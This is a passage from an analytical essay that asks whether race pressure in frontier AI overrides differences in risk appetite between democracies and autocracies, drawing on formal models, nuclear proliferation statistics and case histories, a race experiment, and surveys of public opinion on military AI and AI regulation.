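$$x_1 = \frac{0.015\,V}{s}$$

and if the formula gives more than 1, the leader picks 1. Compare a leader who bears 90% of the loss with one who bears 30%.

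| Value of winning, V | Risk chosen at s = 0.9 | Risk chosen at s = 0.3 | Gap | Chance of disaster each adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.3% and 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.1% and 10% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 4.4% and 10% |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% and 10% |

At first pressure drives the two leaders apart. When V doubles from 10 to 20, the gap in chosen risk doubles as well, and the gap in added danger grows from about 2 percentage points to about 9. Beyond V = 20, the leader with the 30% share is already as reckless as possible, so the other begins to catch up. The gap closes completely only at V = 60, when both have reached the ceiling. (As a ratio, the difference doesn't change at all below V = 20. The leader with the smaller share always takes three times the risk.)

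Override occurs here only because risk-taking has a ceiling. Without the ceiling, the gap between regime types would keep growing with V. In practice, being at the ceiling might mean skipping every test that could delay a launch, and a government that still had safeguards to drop would be below it.

The results also depend on how danger is assumed to rise with x. If it rose in proportion, with a disaster probability of 0.1(x₁ + x₂), each leader would take no risk until the value of winning, V, reached a threshold, and the maximum risk beyond it. The threshold is V = 10 for the leader with the 30% share and V = 30 for the leader with the 90% share. The two would therefore behave identically under low and high pressure, but between those thresholds the leader with the 30% share would take the maximum risk and the other would take none.

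The example also gives both leaders the same V. If an electorate would punish a leader for falling behind and a ruling party would not, the elected leader might have V = 30 and s = 0.9, and the party leader V = 10 and s = 0.3. Both would choose a risk of 0.5, so an observer would see no difference between them, even though their institutions gave them different reasons.

Nothing in the mathematics ties the smaller share to autocracy either, since a dictator who expects to rule for life might bear more of a loss than a president about to retire. The difference in s also depends on the size of the disaster. Leaders can survive an accident that ruins one city, and their institutions then determine how much they suffer for it. If a loss of control over AI killed everyone, an elected leader and a dictator would both die, so the difference in s might be small even under weak race pressure.

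### When each leader responds to the other

In the worked example, a leader's best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does, which is convenient but unrealistic. It does depend on the rival in a second example, which uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest formula. Two states are equally capable and know it. Each leader gets 1 from winning safely and 0 if the rival wins safely. A disaster is worth 0 to a careless leader and −1 to a careful one. As before, the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster.

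At a decisiveness of 4, two careful leaders would each choose a safety level of 1, and two careless leaders would each choose 0.5. When a careful leader faces a careless one, the careful leader drops to 0.73 and the careless leader rises to 0.63. The chances of disaster are:

| Leaders | Decisiveness 4 | Decisiveness 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0% | 50% |
| One careful, one careless | 33% | 67% |
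| Both careless | 50% | 75% |

The type of leader can matter a great deal even when rivals' behaviour converges, because each leader's type affects both states' choices. At a decisiveness of 4, the two rivals' safety levels are only 0.1 apart, but replacing the careless leader with a careful one would cut the chance of disaster from 33% to zero. Comparing only the rivals' safety levels could therefore make regimes seem to matter less than they do.

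Doubling the decisiveness halves every safety level and cuts the benefit of replacing the careless leader from 33 percentage points to 17. So even though no leader reaches the ceiling, pressure shrinks the difference here by making disaster likely whoever governs.

In Polborn (2025), all players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. Race pressure therefore seems to override the careful state's risk appetite, since making that state more careful would change nothing, but a change in the reckless state could alter what both of them do. Adding players reduces recklessness in this model, whereas adding firms increases it in Polborn's 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. The effect of the number of competitors thus depends on how one sets up the race.

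*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument for override further. In its model, the cost of a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The leader's share of the cost then cancels out too, and institutions could matter only by changing how much leaders want to win. The cost doesn't cancel in the worked example, because each state's recklessness adds to the danger. Leaders are close to the cancelling case if they believe the rival will build an equally dangerous system whatever they do, but not if they think two careless programmes are worse than one.

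The effects of the prize and the unshared loss on a race are also hard to separate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate them for three AI laboratories that each bear only part of the danger they create. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize before the unshared loss closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, as V and 1/s do in the worked example.

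### Restraint and secrecy

Greater danger can also make rivals slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they keep pace with safety research. In between, either can happen, so two identical pairs of rivals could behave differently because they expect different things of each other.

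Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms considered society's losses as well as their own. The equivalent for states would be leaders who bear a larger share of the loss, so institutions could partly determine whether two rivals race at all.

Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a numerical example in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret effort to catch up would take less than six months. In this example, voluntary cooperation can last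 almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

Gan treats the countries as a generic leader and follower, with assumed payoffs. But if a closed party-state is harder to monitor than a country with a free press and independent courts, regime type would affect whether either side could safely slow down, even if both leaders had the same appetite for risk.

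## Telling the two effects apart: research designs and cross-national statistics

The mathematical models do not establish whether pressure closes or widens the gap in risk appetite between democracies and autocracies. An experimenter would ideally take many similar states, randomly make half of them democracies and half autocracies, give half of each group a dangerous rival, and compare the risks that governments accept in the four resulting groups.

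Nobody can do this, but history has supplied a few cases for each group. Nuclear weapons offer the most:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure | Canada | Brazil under military rule |
| Strong pressure | Israel, India | The Soviet Union, China under Mao |

Autocracies that faced weak pressure but had the means to build nuclear weapons are the hardest cases to find. Plenty of dictatorships have had no serious foreign enemy, but most of them also had no reactors, few physicists and little money, so we can't infer their appetite for risk from their restraint. Brazil's dictatorship did have the means. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

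Frontier AI offers no cases under weak pressure, since the two leading countries are each other's rivals (though China may feel less pressure). Comparing regimes under equally strong pressure can still provide evidence against an override, but it can't confirm one. If the two regimes accept very different risks, pressure has not overridden the difference between them, at least not at that level of pressure. If they accept the same risk, pressure may have erased a difference, or there may never have been one. Paired comparisons of American and Soviet programmes in the Cold War have the same limitation.

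### What a test of override needs

Let T stand for race pressure, from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme), and let R be 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy. Here are two invented equations for the percentage chance of catastrophe that a government accepts:

$$\text{risk} = 2 + 5T + 3R$$

$$\text{risk} = 2 + 5T + 3R - 3TR$$

| | Gap between regimes at T = 0 | Gap between regimes at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
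| First equation | 3 points (2% and 5%) | 3 points (7% and 10%) |
| Second equation | 3 points (2% and 5%) | 0 points (7% and 7%) |

The first equation describes a parallel rise, in which pressure can add more risk than autocracy does but the gap between regime types never changes. In the second, the extra term −3TR shrinks the gap as pressure rises. This term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Only the second equation describes override, so a study testing for override has to estimate the interaction.

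A study that leaves out the interaction can mislead in either direction. Suppose the second equation is true and a researcher has the same number of cases in each of the four groups. A model without the interaction would estimate that autocracy adds 1.5 points at every level of pressure, the average of 3 and 0. It would give the same estimate if the gap really were 1.5 points everywhere. If nearly all the cases came from states under strong pressure, the estimate would be close to zero, and the researcher might conclude that regime type never matters.

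Interactions are also hard to measure. With cases spread evenly over four groups, the change in the gap has twice the margin of error of the average gap, because it depends on four small groups instead of two large ones. Measuring it as precisely as the average gap takes about four times as many cases.

### Why the cases are hard to compare

There are few cases to study. *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling* (2023) uses a timeline by the political scientist Philipp Bleek in which 31 countries at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 pursued them and 10 acquired them.

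Regimes also help to create the threats they face. In *Making it Personal*, a draft article on who seeks nuclear weapons, Way and Weeks (2012) cite evidence that personalist dictators get into more conflicts than other leaders. Comparing only regimes with equally many conflicts would therefore hide part of the effect of personalist rule. Way and Weeks liken this to studying how education affects earnings while holding occupation constant, even though education partly determines occupation. They therefore leave conflicts out of their main models.

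That is sensible for estimating the total effect of a regime, including the trouble it causes. But the override claim is about how different regimes behave under *equal* pressure, so the comparison Way and Weeks try to avoid is closer to the one needed to test it.

Threats can also change regimes. In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war against India, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. The defeat made India look more dangerous, ended General Yahya Khan's military rule and brought Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to power. Bhutto launched a bomb programme within weeks. The threat, the regime, the leader and the nuclear policy all changed within about two months, so their timing can't show which of the other three changes caused the new nuclear policy.

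Governments also hide these programmes. Debs and Monteiro quote a 1974 statement by Bhutto that Pakistan "would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme if its conventional arms were adequate. The programme was already two years old. Admiral da Fonseca's remark has a similar problem, because by Way and Weeks's dates Brazil was pursuing nuclear weapons throughout his time as minister. He may have been misleading people, he may not have thought of Brazil's nuclear work as a bomb project, or the dates may be wrong.

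Scholars who study the same records disagree about when programmes began and which countries to include. One widely used list dates the start of Iraq's programme to 1982, and another dates it to 1973. The first also includes Libya and Egypt but not Sweden; of those three, the second includes only Sweden.

Threat is no easier to measure. Etel Solingen, a political scientist who studies the domestic politics of nuclear choices, asks whether Iraq's leaders after Saddam Hussein saw Iran the way his regime had. If they didn't, the threat depended partly on the regime. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, judge threats case by case from what each state perceived. This comes closer to race pressure, which depends on what leaders believe. But a paranoid dictator will then score as highly threatened, and the effects of the dictator's paranoia will appear in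 the statistics as effects of the threat.

Finally, researchers often have to infer risk-taking from outcomes, which depend partly on luck. Starting a nuclear programme is a deliberate choice, which avoids this problem, but the risks a government accepts by starting one are mainly sanctions, isolation and perhaps a preventive attack. A government willing to accept these could still handle its plutonium very carefully. Statistics on which governments seek nuclear weapons are therefore at best a rough guide to which would cut corners on safety.

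### Who has sought nuclear weapons

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They used hazard models, which estimate how likely a state is to take a step in a given year if it hasn't already. They measured threat by long-running rivalries and military disputes, and regime type by the Polity index, which scores how democratic a country's institutions are. According to Way and Weeks's summary of the results, neither democracy nor democratisation had a clear effect on exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons.

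Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reached much the same conclusion about democracy in a 2007 article, *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, using separate measures of conventional and nuclear threats. They thought claims about the influence of domestic politics were "much exaggerated". Way and Weeks cite both studies as evidence that security motives frequently matter.

PNNL, an American national laboratory that used Singh and Way's data, notes that their results identify which variables are statistically significant but don't make clear how important each one is relative to the others. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that threats matter and regimes don't. Even a clear ranking of the variables would not show that threats override regime type, for the reason the first equation illustrates.

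The more serious problem is that both studies placed all autocracies on a single scale with democracies. Way and Weeks argue in *Making It Personal* (2014) that this hid a large difference among autocracies. A personalist ruler who fears a coup has reason not to build a competent army, since its generals might turn on him. Nuclear weapons could deter foreign enemies without giving those generals more power, and few people at home can object to the cost. Weeks told the magazine On Wisconsin that such leaders "don't really internalize" the international costs of a nuclear programme, which means, in the terms of the worked example above, that they bear a smaller share of the loss.

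The 2012 draft covers 1946 to 2009 and follows each country until it acquires nuclear weapons. For the years up to 1999, Way and Weeks measure personalist rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether the ruling party's top committee is a rubber stamp. They ran their models with two sets of programme dates: an updated version of Singh and Way's and a slightly modified version of Jo and Gartzke's.

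| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuing it, personalist regimes relative to others, with controls | 5 to 11 times | 6 to 26 times |
| Chance of starting in a given year, personalist regimes relative to others, with controls | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

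The figures for starting a programme are probably the most informative. The others count every year of pursuit, so a regime that takes a long time to fail appears more eager for a bomb than one that succeeds quickly. Libya, which never built a bomb, contributes 34 years under Singh and Way's dates.

The figures for starting also rest on the fewest events, 17 starts on one set of dates and 15 on the other. Only four of the eight estimates behind the last row are statistically significant at the 5% level. In the simplest model with Singh and Way's dates, the 95% margin of error runs from slightly below 1, the value for no extra risk, to almost 7. Still, all eight estimates are in the same direction, and personalist rule remained significant in the models of pursuit when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya.

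### What the numbers imply for party-states

The finding is about personalist rulers. Way and Weeks found no significant difference between democracies and the remaining autocracies, which include most party-states. With Singh and Way's dates, these autocracies' estimated odds of pursuing the bomb were about 1.5 times those of democracies, but the margin of error, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about half to about five times. The data are therefore consistent with party-states being either more cautious than democracies or much less cautious.

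The results also depend heavily on which leaders count as personalist. Way and Weeks include Stalin and Mao, whom Geddes's typology places in single-party regimes, and exclude Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin. I think this coding is defensible, since Stalin and Mao did dominate their parties. However, both ruled communist states that faced a hostile, nuclear-armed United States, so their nuclear programmes may have resulted as much from that pressure as from personal rule. The tests that dropped one country at a time did not drop the Soviet Union or China.

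### Whether anyone has tested the interaction

Way and Weeks's main measure of threat is the number of countries that a state borders by land or across a narrow stretch of sea. They chose it because a dictator can't easily change it, but it is a poor measure of race pressure. Brazil borders ten countries and territories, yet one of its navy ministers saw no threats, while South Korea's only land border is with North Korea. When Way and Weeks replaced borders with measures of rivalry or military disputes, the estimated effect of personalist rule grew slightly. So personalist regimes sought the bomb more often than other regimes with a similar record of rivalry, which is some evidence that race pressure doesn't override regime-type differences.

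Way and Weeks's study is weak evidence on whether threat overrides regime type, because it includes no interaction between personalist rule and threat. Their models assume that personalist rule multiplies the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by the same number whether a state has no rivals or several. If that number is 5, personalist rule raises a 1% chance of pursuit to about 5%, a 50% chance to 83%, and a 90% chance to 98%. The gap in percentage points widens and then narrows, but it narrows only because a probability can't exceed 100%, so the narrowing is not evidence that threat overrides regime type.

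Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, complain that most quantitative models of nuclear proliferation add up the effects of separate variables without including interactions. They argue that the resulting average effects are "relatively useless", particularly for changes over time.

The dates in Way and Weeks's appendix suggest why. By Singh and Way's coding, 17 countries began pursuing nuclear weapons after 1945. Eight began before 1970, the year the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and five of those were democracies: Britain, France, Israel, Australia and India. Nine began in 1970 or later, and none of those was an established democracy, though South Korea and Pakistan had recently held contested elections. A study that pools the whole period could easily find that democracy makes no difference, even though the patterns before and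 after 1970 differ sharply.

Democracies may have taken the treaty more seriously, or many of them may have felt safe under American protection. The treaty's own effect is uncertain. Of the 13 quantitative studies tallied in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six associated it with less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Jeffrey Kaplow found in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that the factors that predict nuclear programmes have changed over the nuclear age.

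### How well the variables predict

A variable can fit past cases well and still fail to predict new ones. In *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables from earlier studies for this problem. According to Solingen and Malnight, Bell first checked whether each variable's effect held up when the other variables in the model changed, then built models on some cases and used them to predict others. Bell also used random forests, which repeatedly split the cases by whichever variables best separate them and so can detect interactions that nobody specified in advance.

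The models predicted new cases poorly, and no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. This equally undermines confident claims about threats and about regimes. It doesn't show that either is unimportant, as Bell warns. Measures of threat may do badly, for example, because a threat affects policy only after a country's leaders have interpreted it.

Kaplow and Gartzke had more success with a narrower question. *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling* reports their finding that having a nuclear-armed rival was the strongest predictor of whether a state able to build nuclear weapons went on to acquire them. This is probably the best statistical evidence that race pressure matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that race pressure overrides regime type.

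The deep-learning study reports over 90% accuracy from a neural network with 41 variables. This doesn't answer Bell, because the test was much easier. The researchers divided 4,587 yearly observations at random, so the network could learn from a country's record in 1985 and 1987 and then "predict" 1986. Most observations were also of countries with no interest in nuclear weapons, which makes high accuracy easy to achieve. A better test would be to predict outcomes for a country the network had never seen, or for a decade after its training data.

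### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Researchers can also follow one country through a change of regime, which holds its geography and much of its history and culture constant. Way and Weeks did a statistical version by looking only at changes within countries, and found that personalist rule was still associated with pursuing nuclear weapons. But a before-and-after comparison separates the effects of regime and threat only if one changes while the other does not. In three countries that gave up nuclear programmes, regime and threat changed at about the same time.

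| | Threat eases | Regime changes | Programme ends (Singh and Way's dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Agreements with Brazil, 1979–80 | Elected president, 1983 | 1990 |
| Brazil | Agreements with Argentina, 1979–80 | Civilian president, 1985; directly elected president, 1990 | 1990 |
| South Africa | Agreement on Cuban withdrawal from Angola, 1988 | First election open to all races, 1994 | 1991 |

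Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military governments in the 1970s. Their relations began to improve while the generals still ruled. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980, but both nuclear programmes continued. Then a foreign defeat again changed a regime, when Argentina's loss to Britain in the 1982 Falklands War discredited the junta and led to elections the following year. Civilian presidents in both countries opened nuclear sites to each other's officials, and in 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear explosives.

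On these dates, Argentina's programme outlasted military rule by about seven years and Brazil's by about five. (Some historians doubt that Argentina ever had a dedicated weapons programme.) So neither a friendlier neighbour nor an elected government was enough by itself to end the work quickly. Perhaps it took both, or perhaps civilians needed several years to gain control over the officers and scientists involved. Another explanation, from Solingen and Malnight, is that since the 1970s governments have tended to abandon nuclear weapons when they open their economies to the world. Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, the presidents who signed the 1990 declaration, were both opening their economies.

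South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. De Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The white minority still held power, so this was not the decision of a democratic government. The threat had fallen, with Cuban troops leaving Angola and the Cold War ending. But de Klerk was also preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress, and may not have wanted a future black-led government to inherit the weapons. If so, the prospect of regime change affected nuclear policy several years before the change took place, and a data set that records only the regime in power each year would not show that effect.

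Pakistan comes closer to a clean comparison, because its regime kept changing while the threat from India remained. Bhutto's elected government pursued the bomb, and so did General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq after overthrowing Bhutto in 1977. Elected governments returned in 1988 and kept the weapons, and one tested them in 1998. We would expect this continuity if race pressure overrides regime type in the decision to build a bomb. However, the army held much of the power over nuclear policy even under the later civilian governments, so control of that policy changed less than the formal changes of government suggest.

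## Behavioural experiments and opinion surveys

In Pakistan, the army's control over nuclear policy made it harder to compare regimes. Experimenters can avoid such problems by designing the race themselves, and pollsters can ask people under different governments the same questions, but neither can randomly assign countries to democracy or autocracy.

### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

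A player who had made unsafe moves and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their own earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less safe than the other, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the rival plays safe for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A single unsafe move wins the race outright and raises expected earnings to about 103 units under the 60% rule and 99 under the 90% rule.

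Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely under the 90% rule than under the 60% rule, and that people's general taste for risk would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe moves after the first round was 56% under both rules.

The share was 64% under the 10% rule, which the researchers added later. The difference from the other two rules is barely significant in a simple comparison, where the 10% rule has the higher share, and not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex. The three groups also took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the group under the 10% rule but 23% of the group under the 60% rule, so participants were not cleanly randomised to different levels of danger.

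To measure taste for risk, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice barely predicted later play. In their full model, the margin of error for the boldest gamblers' odds of playing unsafe ranged from 30% lower to 26% higher than the odds for the most cautious.

This result is consistent with a race overriding individuals' own attitudes to danger, but it is only a hint. Every participant had a rival, so we don't know whether the gambles would have predicted unsafe development by people working alone. One choice among gambles is also a crude measure, and such measures usually predict little in other repeated games.

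### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. In the version of their logistic regression that treats the rival's last move, the player's own last move and race position as separate influences, the coefficient for an unsafe move by the rival is 0.86. That multiplies the odds of playing unsafe by about 2.4 ($e^{0.86} \approx 2.4$), enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

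Race position is more complicated. In that same version, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly *more* likely to play unsafe. The result about falling behind appears only when the effect of position is allowed to depend on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficient for each step of lead is then −0.30 if both had played safe, but an interaction adds 0.47 if the player had just played unsafe, which reverses the sign. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives:

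| Previous round | Odds of playing unsafe, for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | 34% higher |
| Only the rival played unsafe | 8% higher |
| Only the player played unsafe | 16% lower |
| Both played unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind was associated with more unsafe play among people who had just been careful, but less among those who had just been reckless. The last three rows each sum several uncertain estimates, so they could be quite inaccurate. The pattern partly fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a player who is behind may gamble, but the model would not predict the reversal among people who had just been reckless.

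A player's position in this game also reflects their past choices. An unsafe move gains half a step on a safe one, so a player who is one step ahead must have played unsafe two more times than the rival. Some people may play unsafe more often throughout the game, so they would tend to take the lead and still play unsafe once ahead. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, and it makes the effect of position hard to separate from habit.

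Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than planned ones because researchers can try many combinations of variables, and some will look significant by luck. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is about 64%. The −0.30 coefficient has a p-value of 0.048, which rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out what the player did in the first round.

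The rival's last move is a more reliable predictor, with p-values of 0.002 or less in the main regressions. The association is weaker in the regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start. In that regression, for a player who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival is associated with about 1.3 times the odds of playing unsafe next, compared with 1.8 times in the full version of the main model, and the p-value is 0.057. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs who were both reckless anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations don't isolate cause and effect, since the rivals' moves weren't assigned at random.

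The experiment never varied race pressure, which is the larger gap in its evidence on whether that pressure overrides regime differences. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much danger people would accept with no rival or a bigger prize. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone.

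Experimenters could test the question more closely by varying whom players answer to. Some players could make decisions for a group that can vote them out, others for a committee that can remove them, and others only for themselves. Half of each set could be offered a large prize and the rest a small one. This design could directly estimate the interaction between pressure and accountability, although players would risk only £2 and a pretend office, which is far less than a party leader who risks prison.

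### Support for military AI in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. China was the only closed autocracy among them. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

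| Country | All six uses | Lethal force without human intervention | AI's benefits | AI's risks | Willingness to use military force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 4.56 | 5.27 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.12 | 4.30 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 5.28 | 4.27 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.99 | 3.72 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 5.43 | 4.80 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 5.30 | 4.89 |
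| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.91 | 4.02 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 5.07 | 4.81 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 5.39 | 4.94 |

China has the highest average support, but support doesn't closely follow regime type across the countries. Support in Taiwan, a democracy, is almost as high as in China, and Taiwanese respondents are slightly more willing to accept autonomous lethal force. The gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, both democracies, is a little wider than the gap between China and the United States. Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, and the rest is among people within the same country.

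Taiwan and China could have similar levels of support for military AI because each feels threatened by the other, which would fit the argument that rivalry makes states alike, or because both publics are unusually optimistic about AI. Optimism was the strongest predictor of support in the survey. Each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use force.

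The evidence on fear of rivals is mixed. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, by 0.10 per point. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see a security dilemma, in which AI is dangerous but their own country needs it because other countries are building it. These respondents might instead simply regard AI as important, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two explanations.

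Distrust of Russia was associated with slightly more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Moving from full trust to none would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Distrust of China had no clear association with support anywhere, including in Taiwan and the United States. This comparison of individuals therefore provides no clear evidence that fear of China drives American enthusiasm for military AI.

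### Why the averages are hard to compare

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying attitude would give the same scores in each country. The six-item average failed this test, and separate averages for lethal and non-lethal uses only just passed. The researchers advise treating the country averages as approximate.

The averages also leave out people who selected "cannot assess" for every use, who ranged from 7% of respondents in China to 29% in France. Across the survey, people who gave no rating tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines deciding who lives or dies. The French average therefore probably overstates French support, and the gap between China and France may be wider than the table shows.

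Asking people to choose between two options avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of proposed AI rules and asked them to pick one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They combined these features at random to estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would pick a proposal.

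| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 points | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
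| India | 4.77 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, yet had the weakest preference for safety when they had to choose. In China and India, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Differences in how people use rating scales may explain part of this. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style rather than differences in preference. Regulation can also mean different things. Someone who wants the government to direct AI development favours regulation, but may not want to slow development down.

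These choices fit poorly with the view that rivalry produces similar attitudes. The two leading AI powers differ by more than 15 percentage points in their preference for safety, while the United States and the United Kingdom, which face rather different race pressure, differ by about five. People also cared no less about safety when the rules concerned war, where rivalry is most obvious. Across all seven countries, the preference for safety was 13.7 points for AI in warfare, 12.1 in the workplace and 11.8 in policing.

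The difference between China and the United States need not come from their regimes. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may put more weight on growth through technology because their countries are at an earlier stage of development. Development can't fully explain the difference, since Brazil and South Africa are in the same World Bank income group as China but clearly favour safety. However, both have much smaller AI industries than China, and seven countries are too few to separate the effects of income, industry and political system.

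### Telling people that a rival is ahead

Neither survey gave respondents information about a rival's progress, so neither measures the effect of race pressure. Jungherr and colleagues cite work by Matthew DiGiuseppe and others (2025) that links perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. Such a link would show that pressure can change opinion, but not whether it brings the opinions of people under different regimes closer together.

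A survey experiment could test this among citizens. Researchers would tell a random half of a Chinese sample and a random half of an American sample that the other country had taken the lead, and tell the rest that their own country was comfortably ahead. They would then ask everyone how much risk to accept. If the gap between Chinese and American answers nearly vanished among those told their country was behind, this would be direct evidence that race pressure overrides regime-type differences in public opinion. With 1,000 people in each country and answers as varied as those on military AI, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment could therefore detect the disappearance of a gap as large as the half-point difference between China and the United States on military AI.

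War games come closer to studying the people who make these decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes one in which expert players act as American national security officials during a fictional crisis with China in 2026. A US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The players recommend a response to the president and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then make a second round of decisions. They have to decide how far to trust a risky technology while a rival is close by, much as real officials might.

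But the game was designed to compare human players with language models, and it has no Chinese team facing the same choice. It also fixes the president's priorities in advance: first protect American lives, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation. If regimes differ in how much danger they accept, much of the difference would probably lie in their leaders' orders, and here every player receives the same ones. A more useful version for this question would let players choose the priorities and have Chinese officials play the same crisis from China's side.

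### From opinion to policy

Public attitudes bear on whether race pressure overrides regime-type differences only if they affect what governments do. A democratic government may not adopt the safer policies its public prefers. Even American voters who know that their government is taking more risk than they want may care more about other issues. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach as emphasising innovation and relying on the market, which differs from what their American respondents chose.

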